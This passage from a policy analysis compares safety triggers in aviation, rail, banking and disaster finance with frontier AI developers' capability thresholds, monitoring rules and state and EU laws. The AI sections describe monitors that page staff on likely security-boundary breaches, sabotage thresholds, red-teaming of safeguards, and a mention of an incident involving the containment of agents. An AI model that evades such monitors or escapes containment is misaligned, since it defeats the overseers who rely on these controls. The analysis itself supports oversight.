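The price then fell because FAA engineers questioned a technical requirement. Military designers assumed that the air in a tank had to contain no more than 9% oxygen, and the FAA had told the second panel to assume 10% unless its data showed otherwise. FAA tests found that 12% was low enough to protect an airliner from ordinary electrical faults. A system could therefore produce less nitrogen, which let it run on the aircraft's existing compressed air without its own compressor. In Smithsonian magazine's *Safer Fuel Tanks*, the FAA's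 John Hickey credits the breakthrough to "challenging assumptions".

The FAA began sharing this design with industry in May 2002. The FAA's proposed rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2005), gives an estimated weight of 100 to 250 pounds per system and a cost of $140,000 to $225,000 per aircraft, including installation. The second panel's full system for a large airliner weighed at least 1,120 pounds, though it protected every tank and the new one protected only the centre tank. Boeing applied to put the new system on the 747 within six months, well before any rule required it.

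The FAA's final rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (July 2008), came twelve years after TWA 800 exploded. Its indicator is the share of operating time when the vapour in a tank could burn, which regulators can calculate without waiting for an accident. The first panel had found averages of up to 30% in some centre tanks, and the 2005 proposal required a retrofit above 7%. The final rule gave airlines until the end of 2016, about 20 years after the explosion, to stop carrying passengers in unprotected high-risk aircraft, with a possible one-year extension.

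| Date of estimate | Scope | Cost | Benefit | Cost per dollar of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Ten years | At least $20 billion | At most $2 billion | At least $10 |
| 2001 | World fleet, 2005–2020 | $9.9–20.8 billion | $0.22–0.44 billion | $39–53 |
| 2005 | US fleet, 2006–2055 | $808 million | $495 million | $1.60 |
| 2008 | US fleet, 2008–2042 | $1,012 million | $657 million | $1.50 |

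The cheaper design explains only part of the improvement. In its 2008 estimate, the FAA valued a life at $5.5 million, compared with the 2001 panel's $2.7 million. It also assumed that an earlier rule against sparks would prevent 50% of explosions, rather than the panel's 75%, which left more for inerting to prevent. If the FAA had used $3 million and 75%, the cost per dollar of benefit would have been $4.30. The changed assumptions therefore account for a nearly threefold improvement, and the new design, together with differences in the fleets and periods studied, accounts for about a ninefold one.

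The main dispute was over how effective the earlier rule would be. The airlines' trade association, the Air Transport Association of America, thought it would prevent 90% of explosions and Airbus suggested 75% to 90%, which would have left inerting with few benefits. The FAA replied that mechanics and engineers kept creating unforeseen ignition sources, and that the airlines had supplied no data for their figure. In its *Briefing for Susan E. Dudley* (2008), a presentation to the White House office that reviews regulations, the association still opposed the inerting rule as written.

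The rule failed the break-even test even on the FAA's own assumptions, which gave a 26% chance that benefits would exceed costs. For retrofits, the FAA's totals imply a benefit of about $99,000 per aircraft and a lifetime cost of about $160,000. A trigger set at break-even would not have fired by 2008. The FAA adopted the rule anyway because it regarded further explosions as virtually certain and now had a practical way to prevent them. It also noted that preventing one crash with 190 people on board by 2012 would cover the whole cost. European regulators planned to require protection on new designs but had not decided whether retrofits were worthwhile.

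A regulator using the "grossly disproportionate" standard would have acted sooner. If that standard requires safety measures that cost up to three times their benefit, inerting qualified by 2005 at the latest, and the retrofit rule came at least three years late.

### Positive train control

Positive train control brakes a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or enter a closed section of track. The NTSB began calling for such protection after two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Several railways tried these systems, but few installed them widely. The Mercatus Center's *Positive Train Control* quotes the Federal Railroad Administration, the industry's regulator, as saying that "prohibitive capital costs" had held them back. In 1999 an advisory group told the regulator that the safety benefits alone would not cover the cost.

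On 12 September 2008, a commuter train driver who had been sending text messages ran a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Thirty-four days later, President George W. Bush signed a law requiring train control by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or especially poisonous chemicals. The Federal Railroad Administration (2010) described the law as a decision to require the system "despite the implementation costs".

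The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that the regulator estimated those costs at $9.5 billion over the first 20 years at a 7% discount rate, or $13.2 billion at 3%. The regulator put the safety benefits at about $440 million and $674 million respectively, so the system would cost around 20 times its safety benefits.

The accident record supports that estimate. The NTSB counts about 150 accidents since 1969 that train control could have prevented. About 300 people died in them, or six a year. Spread evenly over 20 years at 7%, the cost is about $900 million a year, or $150 million for each death prevented. For fuel tanks, the FAA valued each life saved at $5.5 million. Counting injuries and damage would narrow the gap but not close it.

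Supporters could still argue that train control has commercial benefits, because a railway that knows exactly where its trains are can run more of them. The Mercatus Center points out that if some railways installed the system voluntarily because they expected it to pay, it is unclear why the others needed a law. The commercial benefits were also uncertain, and in 2013 GAO described them as future opportunities.

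GAO also warned that most railways would have trouble meeting the 2015 deadline. Congress extended it to 2018, with a further two years for railways that had made enough progress. In December 2017, almost two years after the original deadline, a passenger train took a curve too fast near DuPont, Washington, on a line where the system was not yet working, and three people died. The industry finished in December 2020, five years after the original deadline. On the regulator's figures, the system's safety benefits alone had never justified its cost.

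### Banks that run out of capital

American bank regulators have the closest thing to a complete trigger. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which limits regulators' freedom to wait.

The indicator is a bank's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Regulators place each bank in one of five categories, from "well capitalized" to "critically undercapitalized". A bank normally counts as undercapitalized if its capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets. It must then submit a plan to rebuild its capital, usually within 45 days, and accept limits on its growth. Once a narrower measure of capital falls to 2% of total assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close the bank or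 justify another course.

After the 2008 crisis, Congress asked GAO to review how well this had worked. In its 2011 report, *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness*, GAO found that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. More than 300 institutions had failed since 2007, costing the fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that never went through it.

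GAO blamed the choice of indicator. Capital is a lagging indicator because it falls only after a bank admits that its loans have gone bad. For example, a bank with $100 million of loans and $10 million of capital might have $9 million of worthless loans but have written off only $1 million. It would report $9 million of capital when it really had $1 million. By the time the reported figure falls below the threshold, the bank may have no capital left. GAO tested other indicators, including earnings and liquidity, and found that they helped predict failures. It recommended that regulators consider adding a trigger that did not depend on capital.

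Some of the largest banks to fail never reached the triggers. Washington Mutual, the biggest bank failure in American history, still counted as well capitalized when regulators closed it in September 2008. So did Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. At IndyMac, a California lender that failed in July 2008, the Treasury's inspector general found that an official at the bank's regulator had let it backdate an $18 million injection of capital, which kept it well capitalized on paper.

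Regulators also had the power to act before a trigger fired. GAO found that examiners had usually noticed problems well before a bank failed, but that regulators did not consistently take formal action. A better indicator would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

The losses don't prove that the triggers were useless. Some banks may have raised more capital to avoid them, and a review of failed banks doesn't include those successes. In a 2001 study of banks in the years after the law passed, Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found evidence that some had raised capital for this reason.

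### Money agreed before a disaster

The World Bank set up its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 to 2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Bank argued that $100 million in July 2014 could have severely limited the outbreak. Money on that scale arrived three months later, after cases had increased tenfold. The facility therefore bought insurance in 2017. Investors put up $425 million through bonds and similar contracts, and agreed to lose some or all of it if an outbreak met written conditions.

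For a coronavirus, the conditions included at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak, at least 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country, and a growing number of cases. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. On 17 April, 11 weeks later, the facility confirmed that the conditions had been met. By then, more than 100,000 people had died. The facility then paid about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each.

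The insurance had paid nothing for an earlier epidemic. Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but too few people died in any other country to trigger a payment. A separate cash fund within the facility did pay about $60 million. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the insurance was badly designed, because money does the most good before an outbreak has spread.

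The conditions were strict because investors wanted published numbers that nobody could dispute, and they would have charged more for insurance that paid out on smaller outbreaks. The facility accepted many misses in order to have few false alarms. It kept its promises, but the trigger came too late to be much help to a country trying to stop an epidemic early.

Humanitarian organisations have tried the opposite approach with floods, using forecasts to release money before the disaster. This is called forecast-based finance. For floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in July 2020, the United Nations used two triggers: a forecast about ten days ahead to start preparations, and a more reliable one about five days ahead to start distributing aid. Its emergency fund released $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households.

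*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), by Ashley Pople and colleagues, compared households that received the money with similar households that the programme had been unable to pay. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets and borrowed less on expensive terms. This is good evidence that the cash helped, but weaker evidence for paying early, because the comparison households received nothing from the programme before or after the flood. Measuring the benefit of paying early would require giving another group the same amount later.

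Early payment is easier to justify for floods than for most dangers. Forecasters can predict floods on large rivers days in advance, but they have no equally reliable forecast for epidemics. A false flood alarm also does little harm, because $53 still helps a poor family if the river doesn't rise. A false alarm that closes a healthy bank does far more damage. Under the cost-loss rule, a trigger for flood payments can therefore fire at a fairly low probability.

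### Which delays did waiting justify?

| Measure | Disaster that prompted it | Late against its own deadline? | Late against break-even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-tank inerting | TWA 800, 1996 | No deadline until the 2008 rule | No, on the FAA's average estimate |
| Positive train control | Chatsworth, 2008 | Yes, by five years | No, counting only safety benefits |
| Prompt corrective action | Savings institution failures, 1980s | Seldom | Probably, for many banks that failed after 2007 |
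| Pandemic insurance | Ebola, 2014–2016 | No | Probably |
| Flood payments in Bangladesh | Earlier floods | No | Probably not |

The economics of waiting supports much of the delay in inerting fuel tanks. In 1998 and 2001, inerting cost at least ten times what it would save, and airlines that had installed the heavy early systems could not have recovered the money. But the price fell because the FAA tested how much oxygen a tank could safely contain, and it could have run that test years earlier. A Philippine Airlines 737 had exploded in Manila in 1990, and the military had decades of experience with inerting. If the FAA had started its research after Manila, the cheaper design might have been ready before TWA 800 exploded.

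After 2002 a falling price was no longer a good reason to wait, so the (r + g)K rule reduced to the break-even test. The FAA's estimate of the total cost rose between 2005 and 2008, partly because fuel had doubled in price. But six years passed between the new design and the final rule, taken up by aircraft approvals, a formal proposal and more than 100 letters of comment. During this period the NTSB's chairman, Mark Rosenker, complained that flammability was "largely unchanged" ten years after the accident, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. On the FAA's average figures the delay caused society no net loss, because the benefits were still lower than the costs. The same procedure would be far too slow for a danger that doubles every few months.

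The airlines also had a financial reason to prefer delay. The FAA estimated that an average mid-air explosion would cause about $1.13 billion of harm, including about $292 million in ticket sales lost across the industry and about $50 million for the aircraft. Airlines would therefore bear about 30% of the harm before any compensation to families, and rivals would share the lost sales. This may have influenced the airlines' view that the earlier rule would prevent 90% of explosions, but it doesn't prove that they were wrong. On the FAA's figures, society had no clear reason to hurry either.

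With both the banks and the pandemic insurance, the people running the schemes were waiting for an indicator that moved only after much of the damage had happened. They were not waiting for a lower price or for the result of a test that could change their decision, so the economics of waiting does little to excuse the delay.

### Why accidents come first

Every American measure above followed a disaster, and Congress passed the double-hull law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. An accident can be a good reason to act if it changes the estimate of the danger, as TWA 800 probably did. The FAA based its accident rate for aircraft with heated centre tanks on only three explosions, in Manila, New York and Bangkok, so each one changed the rate considerably.

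The Chatsworth crash provided much less information. The railways already had about three preventable accidents a year, so one more, even a terrible one, hardly changed the expected harm. The crash also did not make train control cheaper. Congress acted because the public was paying attention, and it probably would not have passed the same law a year earlier on the same evidence.

Politicians have little reason to act before a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, even though the study estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A trigger written in advance could help by obliging officials to act even without public pressure.

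### The limits of famous cases

These examples are well known because something went wrong. Official inquiries rarely examine measures that companies adopted on time, or expensive measures that regulators rightly turned down. The cases can therefore show how delay happens, but not how common it is or how often a written trigger shortens it. A fair test would include every measure that became worth its cost, whether or not an accident followed, and record how long each organisation took to adopt it.

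Medicine has a more systematic record. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) reviewed 462 drugs withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 in at least one country because of side effects. The median time from the first report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over the decades. Some of that delay was reasonable, because one report rarely proves that a drug is dangerous. The review includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it leaves out dangerous drugs still on sale and safe ones that attracted a false alarm.

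In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a harmless product or activity. They judged only four to be false alarms. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still unsure. This suggests that critics exaggerate how often regulators act without need. Because the cases came from the critics' own examples, the study can't show what share of all precautionary measures were unnecessary.

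## What triggers have AI developers and lawmakers written down?

AI developers describe the abilities that worry them in some detail, but they mostly define their thresholds in words rather than numbers, leave their own executives to decide when a model has reached one, and set few deadlines. Few have written a trigger as simple as the one for American banks, which usually have 45 days to submit a recovery plan once their capital falls below a published percentage.

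The three best-known policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025). The table summarizes their main triggers.

| Trigger | Indicator | Threshold | Measure required | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of chemical or biological weapon | Help the model gives to people with basic technical training | Significant help with a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls and security at least as strong as the present ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Already in force |
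| Anthropic, automated research | Ability to replace staff, or the rate of AI progress | All research staff, or twice the earlier rate | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, plus public goals for security and monitoring | The same two people | 30 days for the reviewers; the goals have their own dates |
| OpenAI, "High" | Tests and expert judgement | For biology, meaningful help to novices making a known threat | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Before release; security during development |
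| OpenAI, "Critical" | Tests and expert judgement | For hacking, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same leadership | At once |
| Google DeepMind, automated research | Rate of AI progress, or ability to replace a research team | Progress well above historical rates, or full automation at similar cost | A written safety case and stronger security | Internal governance bodies | Before release or large-scale internal use |

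Most of these deadlines are tied to events, such as a model's release. A company can postpone a release until a safeguard is ready, so it doesn't need to know beforehand how long the safeguard takes to build. But a thief can steal a model before its release, and a model can do damage inside the company that trained it. For those dangers, the time needed to build a safeguard matters, and none of the three companies has published a threshold calculated from it.

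### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has defined its threshold for automated research more precisely than its other thresholds, and there are two ways to meet it. The first is for Anthropic to determine that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost.

The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares this rate with the one it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. A doubling that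 comes from more staff or chips doesn't count.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If better methods and more chips normally make training nine times as effective each year, they would have to make it 81 times as effective in a year, because the second ninefold increase multiplies the first. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, since twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index of capabilities rose at about 2.7 times its earlier rate. If the earlier rate is the right baseline, that increase would have met the numerical condition, but Anthropic would still have had to judge whether AI caused it.

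Because the threshold includes the word "expect", a forecast can meet it before the faster models exist, which gives the company a chance to act in time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

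A forecast is also harder to check than a test score, and outsiders may estimate a different date. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has had trouble settling the wording. The February 2026 version described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools kept it steady,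 the threshold would not be met, although AI would be doubling the rate.

Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady. That is a fair definition of one danger, but a company that owes half its progress to AI also depends on AI systems that could sabotage its work, regardless of how fast it is progressing overall. Anthropic has a separate threshold for the risk of sabotage, which applies to models that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive systems.

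The March 2025 policy also had an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Version 3.4 has no such threshold, although Anthropic notes that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures might be sensible. An intermediate threshold would have the same advantage as ordering the design of the isolated facility before its construction.

### What Anthropic promises by itself

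For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace.

For simple chemical and biological weapons, the two columns nearly match. They differ more at the next threshold, where a model could do the work of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic promises to extend its current protections to more kinds of requests and to share advice on detection with policymakers. It recommends that the industry also protect model weights to about the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop most attacks by leading state hackers.

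The gap between the two columns is widest for automated research. Under the industry column, a developer should argue convincingly that not even state-backed teams or malicious employees, including its chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by misusing its models or stealing their weights. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. In its own column, Anthropic lists research on unusually strong security, complete logs of AI development, regular tests of its models' behaviour, better attacks on its own safeguards, and published risk reports.

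Much of that work is scheduled by date rather than triggered by the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company planned to build an internal system for attacking its safeguards by 1 January 2027 and finished it on 6 October 2026. A date is easy to check and gives staff something to work towards, but it does not change if the danger arrives early. Anthropic can also change these goals, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it.

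Reaching the threshold does create one firm new duty. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold, and the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to judge it, Anthropic must show a nearly complete version to at least one independent reviewer. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. This review is the only measure certain to follow from the trigger, and it is far less demanding than a pause or protection against foreign governments.

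Anthropic has promised to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own protection was at least as good as theirs.

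A close race in which at least one competitor is careless falls between these two cases. Neither promise covers it, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. Such a race is probably the most likely case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the leading American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

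Amodei also announced a small trigger outside the policy. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Lotz reports, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. This trigger needs no lead time because nothing has to be built, and staff can easily tell whether the 14 days have passed. When the rule applies depends on which models Anthropic counts as advancing the frontier. The protection is modest, because the length of the tasks AI can complete grows by only about 9% in 14 days at the pace METR measured in November, and researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Amodei calls the rule experimental and a first step towards a speed limit.

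### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risks it tracks are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger.

The High levels are simply worded but hard to apply. OpenAI places a model at High for biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. It also objects that the High level for hacking requires a model to automate attacks, since AI could make human hackers far more dangerous before it replaces them. Karnofsky's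 weapons tripwire is much more exact because it specifies a budget, a time limit and a chance of success.

For AI research, a model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI gives two signs of the Critical level. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, and the lagging indicator is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months. Three months at that speed would produce about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the trigger fired. Anthropic's trigger requires only a doubling of the pace of progress, and a forecast of that doubling can be enough to set it off.

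Critical has the more severe consequence, because OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It has not yet specified them, and nobody can order, price or schedule a safeguard before it is specified. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. Two weeks earlier, the company had said that the framework still had to change.

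OpenAI addresses lead time in one sentence, promising to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. That is the right idea, but a safeguard that takes two years needs a more definite starting point. OpenAI leaves the standard of proof to "holistic judgment", and in practice it has sometimes accepted weak evidence of danger as enough. In August 2026, for example, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. Being unable to rule out a danger is close to the standard METR recommends in its model policy.

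The framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This last condition still allows a gradual decline, because a company can stay slightly more protective than a rival whose standards keep falling.

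OpenAI's most complete trigger is outside the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors watch models during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule has an indicator, a measure, responsible people and a deadline, and the default in doubtful cases is to pause. OpenAI can adopt such a strict rule because pausing one training run costs far less than halting development.

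### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Google DeepMind recommends security at roughly RAND's third level for the lower threshold and roughly its fourth for the higher. The lower threshold isn't quantified, and it has the same weakness as other lagging indicators because it depends on a speed-up that has already happened. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the industry, and they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

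Meta's framework of February 2025 starts by defining catastrophic scenarios. Meta stops developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of them and Meta cannot reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" creates an unstated exception, because a model does not uniquely enable a scenario once a competitor's model also enables it.

xAI chose actual numbers in August 2025. It aimed to release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test. These thresholds measure how well the safeguards work. They do not indicate when a more capable model would need stronger ones. One in 20 is also generous to an attacker. If each question had an independent 5% chance of an answer, someone who asked 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least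 one.

Amazon's framework, from February 2025, covers weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Amazon promises not to release a model that passes a threshold without appropriate safeguards. In China, 17 companies signed safety commitments in December 2024 that covered testing and security but contained no capability thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI went further in July 2025 with a voluntary framework of "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend development or release. The yellow and red lines resemble the flood planners' signposts and tipping points.

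### Does any policy name a price?

None of these developers has named a cost at which it would adopt a measure it now rejects, or promised to track one. Where they mention cost, it usually limits what they have to do. Meta, for instance, promises to protect the weights of its most dangerous models as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", but doesn't say what would be too expensive. Anthropic's factor of five refers to the price of AI labour, not the cost of safety measures.

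The closest thing to a price trigger is a promise from Anthropic. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and it could adopt one itself "at comparable (or lower) effort or cost", Anthropic will make a significant effort to match or exceed that safeguard. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

In the earlier example of two companies that could each build an isolated facility, the first to build pays $100 million and the second pays $60 million a year later. If the second company had made Anthropic's promise, the first would know that its rival would probably bear a similar cost soon. That would reduce the disadvantage of going first, though the first company would still pay $40 million more. If both companies made only this promise, they could both keep it without ever building, because each could wait for the other to go first.

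The promise is also incomplete as a trigger, because Anthropic has not said who looks for better safeguards, how often, or by what date it would match one. For it to take effect, a competitor would have to disclose how well its safeguard works and roughly what it costs, and developers seldom publish costs.

OpenAI has published a trigger for its new monitoring. It requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model that it rated High for hacking. For Astra, the rule covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches, though the figure varies widely between tasks. It has not written down how low that figure would have to be to justify monitoring other models.

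OpenAI could add a trigger in one sentence, for example by promising to extend the monitoring to every model that uses tools once the overhead falls below 5%, and to publish the overhead twice a year. If the overhead fell as quickly as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, it would go from 20% to less than 1% within about a year.

Anthropic could use such a rule for the classifiers themselves. It promises to keep them at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, but that minimum doesn't rise when better protection becomes cheaper. A company could keep the promise while spending a small fraction of what it once did. Anthropic may well do better, since it says it will maintain or improve its protections. Its regular risk reports, in which it weighs each model's risks against the benefits, would be a natural place to publish the cost of safeguards it has turned down.

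### How outsiders rate the policies

METR's comparison of company policies had grown to cover twelve policies by December 2025. It quotes the passages from each developer's policy that address a given element. Readers can quickly see whether a company addresses a subject, but a vague sentence and a detailed procedure can both count as addressing it.

In the same month, Lily Stelling and colleagues tried to measure the quality of twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries to score how well the companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern their risks. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so developers could improve a good deal without devising new practices. The elements most often missing included numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear thresholds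 for pausing development.

Many of the 65 criteria concern other parts of risk management, so a low total does not prove that a particular trigger is bad. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which removed some obligations and added regular risk reports. GovAI considers those reports valuable but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

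### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these voluntary promises legally binding. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold and how it will respond. The developer chooses the thresholds, but the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

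The fine is at most $1 million per violation. In the running example, the company saves $9.1 million in today's money by delaying the isolated facility for a year, so one fine would not make it build on time, though bad publicity might. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague, because a precise deadline is much easier to break.

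A company's best-known policy may not be the one the state enforces. Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Breaking a promise in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would then violate California law only if those documents contained the same promise or the company had misled the public about it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish a framework, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeated violations. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Neither state requires developers to adopt particular safeguards at particular levels of danger. But the incident reports both states require could become a better indicator than developers have now, if companies report consistently.

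The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a lead time. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies must explain their assumptions.

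A company needs such a forecast to decide when to start building. Suppose a developer expects to reach the next tier in nine to 18 months, and the necessary security takes 12 months to build. It should start at once, because it could reach that tier three months before the security is ready. If it waited for a test to confirm the new tier, the security would be a year late. The forecast helps only if someone compares it with a construction schedule, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to forecast a later date.

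Signing the code is voluntary, but complying with the AI Act behind it is mandatory. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories commit not to proceed with a model if they find its risks unacceptable, but they largely decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

Lotz reports that US states have led regulation so far, while pressure for new restrictions is building in Washington. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place independent evaluators inside companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules. A speed limit would be a new kind of legal trigger because it would depend on how fast a company's models were improving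 as well as on what any one of them could do. Anthropic plans to work out more of the details in a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which its October roadmap schedules for mid-January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

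## Did AI developers act when their triggers were reached?

Since early 2025, AI models have reached several of the thresholds that developers wrote down, so we can now compare what developers promised with when they acted. In most cases the safeguards were working on the day the developer declared the threshold met, but the developer chooses that day. The deadline for safeguards is usually a model's release, and a company that isn't ready can delay the release by a few weeks. Judging whether a company was late therefore also requires asking when it could first have known that the threshold was near.

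| Case | First public sign | Declared met | Measure working | Against its own trigger | Against break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons safeguards | February 2025 | 22 May 2025, as a precaution | 22 May 2025 | On time, perhaps early | Unknowable |
| OpenAI, "High" for biology | February 2025 | 17 July 2025, as a precaution | Partly in April, fully on 17 July 2025 | On time, unless an earlier model had crossed | Unknowable |
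| Google DeepMind, hacking alert | Spring 2025 | Alert only | No completion date | Unknowable | Unknowable |
| Anthropic, classifier gap | August 2026 | Already in force | Incomplete for eleven months | Late | Probably late |
| OpenAI, "High" for hacking | December 2025 | February 2026, and April for GPT-5.5 | At release | On time | Unknowable |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No threshold existed | April 2026 | No trigger | Probably on time |
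| Anthropic, AI-accelerated research | August 2026 | 10 November 2026 | Outside review from August | Probably late, by up to four months | Unknowable |
| OpenAI, containment of agents | July 2026 | No known trigger | After the incident | No trigger | Possibly late |

### Two precautions against biological weapons

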